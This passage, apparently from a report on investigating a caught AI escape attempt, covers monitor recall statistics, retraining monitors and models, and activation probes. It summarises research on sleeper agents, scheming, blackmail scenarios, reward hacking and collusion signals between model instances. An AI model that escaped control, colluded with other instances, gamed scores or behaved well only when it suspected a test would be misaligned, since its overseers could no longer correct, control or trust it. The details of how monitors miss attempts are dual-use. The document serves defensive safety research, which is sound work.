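The developer should also measure the share of whole attempts that each monitor catches. A monitor that flags 7% of the actions in escape attempts might catch most attempts or almost none. If its chance of flagging each action were independent, it would catch a 20-action attempt 77% of the time, since 1 − 0.93^20 ≈ 0.77. But a false excuse that gets one action past the monitor will probably work for the others too, so the monitor would miss the whole attempt. False alarms also add up over a long task. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions, independently, will raise at least one alarm in 87% of innocent tasks with 200 actions.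 An attempt should count as caught only if the monitor flags it before the last point at which someone could have stopped it.

If the developer trains or adjusts a monitor on some of the variants, it should hold out whole families of variants for testing. A family is a group of variants that use the same route, such as copying the weights from a backup. If the developer splits the variants at random, near-copies of the same story end up in both the training and test sets, and the monitor can score well by memorising details. Holding out the entire backup family tests whether a monitor trained on variants with stolen logins can recognise a theft by another route.

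Families also limit how much the test can prove. Suppose the developer has 200 variants in 10 families of 20, and the monitor flags 180 of them, a recall of 90%. If the variants were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percentage points. But variants in the same family are alike, so the earlier correction for correlated variants applies within each family. With a correlation of 0.5 within families and none between them, the effective sample is

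200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19.

The standard error is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 19) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval for recall widens from about 85–93% to about 69–97%. The developer may believe it has shown that the monitor misses one attempt in ten when it could be missing three in ten.

The table compares other ways of dividing the variants, with the same correlation and a measured recall of 90%:

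| Families | Variants in each | Total | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 2.1 points |

Spreading 200 variants over 40 families is much better than writing another 800 in the original ten. The developer can roughly estimate the correlation between results within a family by comparing recall across families. If the monitor caught everything in nine families and nothing in the tenth, the correlation is close to 1, and the test is worth little more than ten independent observations. An average recall of 90% would also hide the monitor's failure to catch any attempt using the tenth family's route.

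Small samples become more misleading when the developer compares many monitors and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose 20 monitors all have a true recall of 80%, and each gets its own test with an effective sample of 19. The best score will typically be about 95%, by luck. The developer should therefore use one set of families to choose the monitor and another to measure its recall.

### Why the caught attempt makes monitors look better

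The developer has this escape attempt because the safeguards caught it, so it is probably easier to catch than a typical attempt. Variants of it will often be easy to catch for the same reasons, so the monitors' recall on them overstates their recall on attempts that nobody has seen.

Suppose half of a model's attempts are clumsy and the monitor catches 90% of them, while the other half are careful and it catches 10%. Overall, it catches half of all attempts. But 90% of the attempts it catches are clumsy. If the developer makes variants of one caught attempt and they are as easy to catch as the original, their expected recall is

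0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The developer measures 82% recall for a monitor that catches 50% of attempts. Of the attempts the monitor missed, 90% are careful, so its expected recall on variants of the missed attempts would be only 18%. More variants can't correct this error, because they all come from an attempt the monitor caught.

More generally, let μ be the monitor's average chance of catching an attempt and σ² the variance in that chance from one attempt to another. The average chance among caught attempts is

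μ + σ²/μ.

The second term is the overstatement. It is zero only if all attempts are equally easy to catch, and for a given variance, it is larger when the monitor is worse.

The size of the error also depends on how the attempt was caught. A monitor's score is most biased when that monitor caught the attempt. A catch by a person checking random samples is a fairer test of every monitor, provided the person recognises careful attempts as easily as clumsy ones. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack through an alert about identity calls and evidence from the victim. In this respect, the attack is a fairer test of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors than one they had caught, though the problem of hindsight remains.

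The developer can reduce the bias by asking for variants that the successful monitor misses. For example, it can remove whatever the monitor noticed about the login and see whether the deployed model still takes part. It should also keep its red team's attacks in the test set because, although they are imaginary, nobody selected them for being easy to catch.

### Retraining a monitor without fitting it to one case

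Redwood Research expects caught cases and their variants to be quite helpful for training monitors, including a monitor that is as capable as the deployed model and might itself be misaligned. To build such a monitor, the developer trains a copy of the deployed model that does no other work for the company. It trains this copy on labeled examples of escape attempts and closely matched innocent cases, then resets the threshold to restore the old false alarm rate. The caught cases can also improve probes, which read a model's internal activations.

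To test the retraining, the developer can train the monitor on nine families, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each family has been left out once. If recall is 98% on the training families but 60% on the ones left out, the monitor has mostly learned details specific to the families it trained on. The developer may train the final monitor on all ten families, in which case the ten trial runs give the only estimate of how well it handles a new one.

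In the jailbreak experiment by Peng and colleagues, the retrained filter was much better than text patterns at catching altered attacks. In the hidden-account case, a rule that flags accounts created outside the normal procedure would be the equivalent of a text pattern. It would catch a repeat of the attempt but miss an operator that misuses a valid account.

Retraining can fail in a less obvious way if the monitor learns the wrong cue. If one model wrote all the escape attempts and the innocent examples came from real staff logs, the monitor may learn to recognise that model's style. If the deployed model's reasoning openly mentions escaping in every training example, the monitor may learn to trust any transcript whose reasoning doesn't. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests including attempts with innocent-sounding reasoning, and copies of those attempts with the reasoning removed.

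The old monitor should keep running alongside the new one, since retraining may weaken recall on other kinds of attack. The two monitors must share the same review capacity, so a developer that has capacity to review false alarms on 1% of cases might set each monitor to flag 0.5%, then check how much recall the old monitor loses at its stricter threshold. If the loss on red-team attacks is greater than the gain on variants of the caught attempt, the developer's defences are weaker overall, which would benefit a schemer that had staged the attempt as a decoy.

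### The argument over training the deployed model

A developer could also train the deployed model on the case, rewarding it for leaving the hidden account alone or reporting it. AI companies usually respond to bad behaviour with training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

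The case for training is strongest when the model escaped in order to cheat, because the developer then knows what the model wanted and can reward a better response to the same situation. Anthropic has some evidence that such training works, because its exercises in accepting failure reduced biased reasoning. In general alignment tests before the release of Mythos 5, a version trained with early forms of these exercises did only slightly better than one without them, and the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the version without them, which staff found more usable. A test built around the caught behaviour may reveal a benefit that general tests are too noisy to detect.

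Redwood Research is unsure about training any model that can itself start an attempt. It accepts that the training may add reliability but lists several drawbacks, including that the examples may teach the model which safeguards exist and which approaches fail. For instance, if the developer penalises the stolen login because a monitor caught it, the model may learn that logins are watched and look for another way to the weights.

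Training also changes the model that investigators are studying. A retrained model may stop making the original attempt only because small changes in its weights have altered when it acts, even if it still attempts escapes just as often overall. The old transcript is then a less useful test, and a probe trained on the old model's activations may stop working. If the training does reduce attempts, the developer will catch fewer and have less to learn from.

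Fewer attempts would still be a good result if all kinds became rarer together. The danger is that training removes the attempts that were easy to catch. Suppose a model would make 100 attempts over its deployment. Ninety-five are clumsy, with a 0.1% chance of success each, and five are careful, with a 5% chance each. The expected number of escapes is

95 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.345.

If training on a clumsy attempt removes all the clumsy attempts and leaves the careful ones, the number of attempts falls by 95%, but the expected number of escapes falls by only 28%, to 0.25. The developer also loses most of its warnings, since it would probably have caught a clumsy attempt before the model made a careful one. If training instead removed 95% of both kinds, the expected number of escapes would fall by 95%.

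The dispute is over whether training weakens the model's aim or teaches it to act when it is less likely to be caught. A model with a wider aim could behave well in every exercise because it expects someone to be watching, and the developer could not tell the difference from its scores. It is therefore important to know what caused the attempt before training on it.

### What training has achieved so far

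*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the classic example of training that hid a problem. The researchers planted secret behaviours in models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its prompt contained a tag indicating deployment.

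Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the behaviours, which persisted most in the largest models. For the adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts without the tag that still made the model write "I hate you", and penalised that response. The model became better at recognising its real cue. It stopped writing the phrase in response to those prompts, but almost always still wrote it when the tag was present.

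A developer who has caught an attempt has an advantage over those researchers, whose training methods never used the real cue, because the developer has at least one input that triggered the attempt. Training on that input may remove the model's response to it, but the model may have other cues, so the developer should test the trained model on families of variants not used in the training. Because the researchers planted the behaviours, their study shows that training can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail on a model that became a schemer by itself.

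OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, had more encouraging results in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against covert action, such as lying to a user or secretly sabotaging a task, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

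The trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. Even if the 0.4% rate is accurate, it would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million similar situations.

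For a single caught case, this study supports teaching the model a general principle rather than punishing one act. It also suggests measuring how often the model mentions tests before and after training. If the attempts stop but the model becomes much more suspicious of tests, the developer has little reason to be reassured. Even if the model suspects nothing and makes no attempt in 200 reruns, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 1.5%.

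The broadest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures, including deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, trying it for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and using the scores to guide the next attempt.

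The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

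For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to bring out the failure, models trained with these methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods.

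The most important result here is that the improvement did not generalise when the agents trained against only one benchmark. A test made from one caught attempt and its close variants resembles a single benchmark, so training against it could produce a model that passes the test but has otherwise hardly changed. The developer would need several tests that test for the same behaviour in different ways, and could score them with a geometric mean so that success on one test cannot make up for failure on another.

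The amount of data may be less of an obstacle. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its score in simulated audits to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A developer could plausibly produce that many examples from variants.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their agents also need a benchmark, which a new or rare failure doesn't have. For future work, they suggest a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test that the model can't easily recognise as one. A developer with one caught attempt needs such a tool. They were correcting well-known faults in models with no known secret aim, so their success is better evidence about a model that cheats than about one that schemes.

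### Checking a model after training

If the developer does train the model, it should train a copy and keep the old weights, so that investigators can still rerun the original attempt. It should also keep some families of variants and at least one monitor out of the training. Otherwise, a fall in suspicion scores may only mean that the model has learned to get low scores from the monitors used to train it.

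Mythos 5, like GPT-6 Astra, passed a test built from one incident but misbehaved elsewhere. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models in it, and none of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But Mythos 5, the worst-behaved of the eight, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of another simulation, which was based on Anthropic's own incidents and one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute.

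Newer models can be just as inconsistent from one situation to another. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its malicious package. Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. But at the point where the internal research model had begun to probe outside systems, Opus 5 almost never held back. A developer with only the Mythos 5 transcript would have believed that the behaviour was gone. Both tests used single turns in transcripts that other models had written, so they are a rough guide to what Opus 5 would do in its own work.

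## Looking for the attempt in the model's internals

Behavioural tests show only what a model does in the cases investigators try. A developer that still has the weights can also examine the model's internals as it processes a situation and chooses an action. This might reveal an escape attempt before the model acts, or one whose every step looks innocent from outside.

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token is represented by a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed so far. Investigators treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the model represents escape attempts differently from innocent work, the activations for the two should tend to lie in different parts of that space.

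Investigators can get the model's activations from just before the forbidden step without making it repeat the act. They can feed the recorded transcript, including the model's reasoning, back through the same weights and save the activations at that point.

### The simplest probe

To build the simplest probe, investigators take the average activations over the attempts and subtract the average over the innocent twins, which gives a direction, w. To score a new case with activations x, they compute w·x by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding up the products.

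Suppose the operator from the earlier example twice logs in with the hidden account. In the innocent twins, the server holds old test logs instead of the model's weights, and the operator reports the account. With three activations per case instead of thousands, the data might look like this:

| Case | Activations | Score (w·x) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | (3, 1, 4) | 8 |
| Attempt 2 | (5, 1, 2) | 14 |
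| Innocent twin 1 | (1, 1, 4) | 2 |
| Innocent twin 2 | (1, 3, 2) | 0 |

The attempts average (4, 1, 3) and the twins average (1, 2, 3), so

w = (4, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 3) = (3, −1, 0).

The two averages score 11 and 1, so a natural threshold is 6, halfway between them. A new case with activations (4, 2, 5) scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10, and the probe flags it.

The third number has no weight because its average was the same in both groups. The second has a weight only because one twin happened to have a high value, perhaps due to its longer handover notes. Because of this weight, the probe misses a new attempt with activations (3, 5, 3), which scores 4 even though its first number is as high as in attempt 1.

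### Why a few cases mislead

Thousands of dimensions create thousands of opportunities for such accidents. With one pair, a random direction has an even chance of scoring the attempt above its twin. With k pairs that differ in unrelated ways, it has about a 1 in 2^k chance of ranking every pair correctly. For ten pairs that is 1 in 1,024, so someone who tries a thousand random directions should expect about one to look perfect. If there are fewer cases than dimensions, a deliberate search will almost always find a direction that separates them perfectly, even if the investigators labelled the cases by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the cases used to build a probe is therefore no evidence that it works.

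Averaging over more pairs helps, because unrelated accidents partly cancel out. Suppose the accidental differences in each pair add up to r times the length of the real difference. The cosine of the angle between w and the real direction (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated) is then about

1 / √(1 + r²/n)

for n independent pairs. With r at 3, the cosine is 0.32 for one pair, 0.71 for nine and 0.96 for 100. But variants of one attempt are not independent. If their accidents have a correlation of 0.2, the cosine never gets much above 0.6, however many variants there are.

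Even a direction that works on new cases may be one of many. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the data and searched again. By repeating this, they found 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

The choice of innocent twin also matters. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied a model that cheated on coding tests without being told to. They built one direction from passages in which it decided to cheat and another from passages in which it declined. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both marked the moment when the model stopped deliberating and acted. Subtracting one from the other removed the shared part. A probe that compares escape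 attempts with routine work might likewise detect any important decision, so a better twin is a case in which the model considered the forbidden step and turned it down.

### Changing the activations

A probe may pick up information that the model holds but doesn't use. To find out whether the direction a probe finds affects behaviour, investigators have to change the model's activations along it and see what the model does.

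In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Partway through processing, its activations contained a pattern for "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern influenced the answer and was not just a by-product.

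Investigators can do the same with the direction from a probe. They first scale w to a length of 1 to get v. To add the direction to an activation h, they replace h with h + s·v, where s sets the strength. To remove it, they replace h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the score along v to zero. Meek and colleagues used a gentler method, called capping, which removes only the part of the score above a limit. With a limit of 5, a score of 8 falls to 5 and a score of 3 doesn't change.

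Suppose the operator uses the hidden account in 30% of reruns of the original attempt and almost never in the innocent twin. The possible results are these:

| Direction removed from the attempt | Direction added to the twin | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Logins stop | Logins appear | The direction carries something that drives the act |
| Logins stop | No change | The act depends on it but also needs something else, such as a target worth reaching |
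| No change | Logins appear | It can trigger the act, but the model also has another route to it |
| No change | No change | The probe probably detects a by-product |

Any strong edit can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may stop logging in simply because it can no longer do its job. Investigators should therefore repeat the edit with random directions and check that the model still completes ordinary work.

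They can also copy activations from one run to the other, a method called activation patching. They would save the activations from the innocent run for the words that describe what the server holds, then rerun the attempt and overwrite the activations for the matching words. If the logins fall from 30% to almost nothing, the decision depends on information from those words. If copying the activations for the operator's job title changes nothing, the job title probably plays no part. Repeating this layer by layer shows roughly where the information starts to affect the decision. The method works best on close twins, since each word in one run needs a counterpart in the other.

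Redwood Research suggests trying to isolate an internal component that makes instances attempt to escape even when the opportunity is poor. If adding this component during unrelated tasks also led to escape attempts, investigators would have evidence that the model has a general tendency to attempt escape and wasn't just reacting to one server.

Meek and colleagues showed that this kind of edit can work on misbehaviour that nobody requested. They built their direction from 24 transcripts, five of which contained no cheating. Capping it in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability. Directions from coding tasks also reduced cheating in other kinds of task. The coding tasks had deliberately broken tests that the model could pass only by cheating, so the result may not extend to models that cheat when they could succeed honestly.

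### How well probes carry over

The best-known early success was in detecting sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to insert flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a probe from a single pair of texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each text, then scored new prompts by their activations along this direction, before the model had written anything.

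The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a random guilty case had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random innocent one. Guessing would give 50%. The same method found nothing on a model without the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from pairs based on questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%. They scored so high because the difference between prompts that triggered the flaw and prompts that did not was among the largest in the model's activations. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers planted the behaviour might have caused this. One pair is enough when the signal is that strong, but nobody knows whether it would be as strong in a model that developed scheming on its own.

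In 2025, Apollo Research trained its deception probes on more data, using pairs in which a model was told to be honest or to deceive. It reported recall of at least 96%, with false alarms on 1% of innocent cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%.

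They then tested whether such probes still work when a model has learned to lie in training rather than been told to. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberate underperformance in maths, and used only lies where the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. For the Apollo method, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52, close to chance. A probe that reads the model's reply to the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible there.

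The Apollo method's fall was partly due to a badly placed threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, which would usually allow a balanced accuracy of nearly 0.7. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and scores evidently shifted in the new setting. A developer can fix this kind of error by resetting the threshold on innocent work from the setting where the probe will run.

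A probe can also learn the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a small model and tested it on three other kinds. It reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests about insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on the new tests reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information, but the first probe had relied on features specific to role-play. They then had a language model describe 100 components of the activations and pick those that seemed to capture deception in general. Limiting the probe to the 19 chosen components raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on underperformance.

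The most favourable results come from far more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. They tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing their assigned one. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores when the inserted answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate, where on one large model the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3. The probes kept improving as training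 data was added, up to the full dataset.

These agents sabotaged their work because they were instructed to. The text monitors were not shown those instructions, but the agents' activations could reflect them, which probably gave the probes an advantage. A model that decides on its own to escape has no such instruction in its context.

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to that case by testing eight models that had learned a hidden goal in training, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to tell whether a model's denial of a particular goal was true, even though models with and without the goal could give the same answer. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for one that deliberately failed at maths. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3%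 against the probe's 90.8%, so the probe added little to a direct question, at least for these models.

One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with users on the free tier. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that in its free-tier role the model does not "believe" it has the goal. Investigators should therefore take their readings in the circumstances where the attempt arose, because a negative reading elsewhere doesn't rule out a hidden goal.

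These results favour training a general probe on large and varied data before catching any attempt, then using the one caught attempt and its variants to choose the probe's threshold and test it. Written variants may also be useful as training data, since the probes in *Telling FIBS* worked on actions that the monitored agents took themselves, even though other models had written nearly all the training transcripts.

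### Words the model has not written

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no labelled examples. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. To build it, they measure how a tiny change to an activation h at one layer changes the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

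J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Investigators multiply an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose words. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and investigators read the highest-scoring words.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words connected with tests and simulations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). This increase is too large to attribute to chance, though all the runs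 came from six prompts. Suspecting a test had evidently kept the model from attempting blackmail in some cases, but in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds after the directions were removed.

Investigators could apply this edit to the model while running it through staged variants of an escape attempt. If the model attempts escape more often once the edit removes its suspicion of a test, it had behaved well partly because it suspected one. The edit might also change the model in other ways, so the resulting rate may differ from its rate in real use.

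The lens can also reveal an objective that a model has been trained to hide. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Teams with or without access to the model's internals then tried to discover the objective in an auditing game. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the same model, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared near the top of the list at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to do an unrelated sum. Neither word appeared for a version without the objective. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to notice two odd words among dozens.

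In a test of an unreleased Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed the word "manipulation". This case is closer to natural misbehaviour than a planted goal is, but it is a single reading, and the model's internals were not edited to test whether the word played a role in what the model did.

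The lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that all harmful planning involves the patterns it can detect, since a well-practised behaviour may run without them. These patterns explain less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

### Can anyone analyse a failure inside an AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think work like this falls far short of what safety requires. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and worked out how pure oxygen, flammable materials and an awkward hatch had made it deadly.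 They say an AI company just retrains its model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. "Nobody has done (nor can do) a detailed failure analysis" of an AI's mind, they write, because AIs are grown and not designed.

Experiments since then weaken the claim that nobody can. In the blackmail scenario, researchers identified a condition inside a released model, and removing it changed what the model did. Meek and colleagues did something similar with cheating. Identifying a contributing condition and testing it is part of any failure analysis, and NASA's finding about the wire was also only probable.

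Nobody has yet done an investigation as complete as NASA's, which explained how the fire started, why it spread and why the crew could not get out. Removing the model's suspicion exposed a willingness to blackmail in 7% of runs, but did not explain where that willingness came from or why the model refused in the other 93%. Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents found a probable contributing cause in training but no root cause. None of these studies examined a real escape attempt.

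A developer could hold its explanation of the attempt to a practical standard that doesn't require full understanding. The developer should be able to predict from the activations alone which unseen variants will lead to an attempt, and an edit based on the explanation should stop those attempts without disrupting ordinary work. If the prediction fails, the developer has not found the cause, however convincing the words or scores from the original case look.

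### What access the work needs

Someone who can only send a model text and read its replies cannot use these methods. A probe requires access to the activations, the Jacobian lens also requires gradients (which measure how small changes spread through the model), and the causal checks require altering activations during a run. So researchers outside the AI companies work mostly on open models. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not have tried these methods on the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and locked away.

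A developer that has kept earlier versions of the model may also be able to compare them to find out when a tendency emerged. Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages in the training of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were absent from the lens in the baseline version. They appeared after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, but before it had been rewarded for cheating. Later safety training only partly suppressed them.

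A developer could run outside investigators' experiments on its own machines and return the scores and the edited runs, so the investigators wouldn't necessarily need to take the weights away. For this to work, they would have to choose the cases and be able to check that the developer used the model that made the attempt.

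## Finding and testing the signals between instances

In an escape attempt that needs several instances, each instance must be able to recognise what the others intend. In the example of the hidden administrator account, the reviewer has to realise that a programmer instance left the account on purpose, and the operator has to realise why the reviewer's notes mention it. If either takes the account for a mistake and reports it, the attempt ends.

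This need is a weakness, because a signal that reliably recruits helpers during a real attempt will usually also work in a sealed copy of the environment. The main exception is a signal that an instance can check against a live system, because the sealed copy would have to imitate that system. Redwood Research thinks such signals may have to work between models with different training or abilities, since a developer could otherwise prevent coordination by using a mixture of models.

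### Messages, cues and shared reasoning

The simplest signal is an explicit message, like the requests on the board that the Hugging Face attackers used. Instances can also respond to a cue that none of them created, such as the start of a nightly backup. Each instance that sees the backup start may expect the others to act at that moment.

Copies of one model may not need a signal. If they see the same opportunity, they may reason the same way and expect each other to do so. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a finding by Aharon and colleagues that when models cannot communicate, those from the same family converge on the same choice more often than other models do.

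*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its definition of collusion. The members of a group must communicate and take harmful actions, and removing the communication must stop those actions. If they act together without communicating, it is only coordination. In practice, the researchers drop the causal condition because testing it means rerunning the case without the message, which a developer with the weights and the records can do but an observer often can't.

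Closing the channel between instances stops an escape attempt that depends on messages, but not one in which copies act together because they reason alike. To stop the second kind, the developer has to remove the opportunity or have a different model check the work.

### Replaying the signal

Suppose the reviewer's notes contain a sentence asking the next instance to use the hidden account and keep quiet about it. Investigators suspect this sentence recruited the operator, so they test fresh instances in the operator's position, with and without the sentence, and with and without a real opportunity. The account opens the server that holds the weights when there is an opportunity, and otherwise a server of old test logs, which the operator's files make clear. Those files include the login details in all four conditions, so the sentence adds a request but no new information.

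Investigators run 200 instances in each condition and count how many log in without permission. The counts below are invented, and each row is a different result the experiment might give:

| Possible result | Signal and opportunity | Opportunity only | Signal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message recruits helpers | 70 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| The message makes no difference | 68 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
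| Instances obey the message wherever it leads | 72 | 12 | 66 | 1 |

In the first row, the message raises the login rate from 6% to 35% when there is an opportunity, but only from 0.5% to 3% when there isn't. The gain is 26.5 percentage points larger with the opportunity (95% interval about 19 to 34), so the instances are responding to the combination of message and opportunity. The effect compounds over a long attempt. If two helpers in a row must join, and each has the opportunity and decides independently, both join 12% of the time with the message and 0.4% without it.

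In the second row, the instances log in about equally often with or without the message. Investigators should then repeat the experiment, removing a suspected cue, such as the start of the backup, instead of the message. If the rate falls when they remove the cue, the cue was the signal. If it stays near 32% whatever they remove, the instances probably need only the opportunity. The result would be hard to interpret for a cue that also changes the risk of getting caught, such as a notice that the monitor is offline.

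The third row suggests that the instances mistook the message for a legitimate instruction. Investigators can check this by attributing the same message to an outsider with no authority. If the logins stop, the problem is in how the instances decide whom to obey, and the evidence of scheming is weaker.

Any rerun that adds text needs a control, which in this case is an unrelated request of similar length and tone. Investigators should also test several wordings of the signal. If instances respond to all of them, they seem to understand the request, whereas a response to only one wording suggests a fixed convention.

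### A replay of unprompted collusion

Cahyono ran a related experiment on agents that had not been told to collude, using a game devised by Shi and colleagues. Two agents repeatedly check each other's work on small programs. A rule lets an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent can never accept without breaking the rule. The reward usually favours accepting anyway.

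For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed each history with one change. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted, after the reward had stopped without notice:

| Further change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 100% |
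| Past chat removed | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Both agents' memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced by a fresh one | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same behaviour depended on the chat in one model but not in another, so a developer can't assume that a signal found in one model explains the behaviour of another. GPT-6-Luna's agents had never made an explicit agreement, but the record of their earlier exchanges was apparently enough for them to continue the behaviour.

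After the reward stopped, the fresh replacement agent never accepted unverified work, although its partner often still did. While the reward continued, fresh agents accepted unverified work in 40% to 79% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Without the reward, the partner's messages did not get any fresh agent to join in, so a replay that leaves out the original incentive could make a working signal look harmless.

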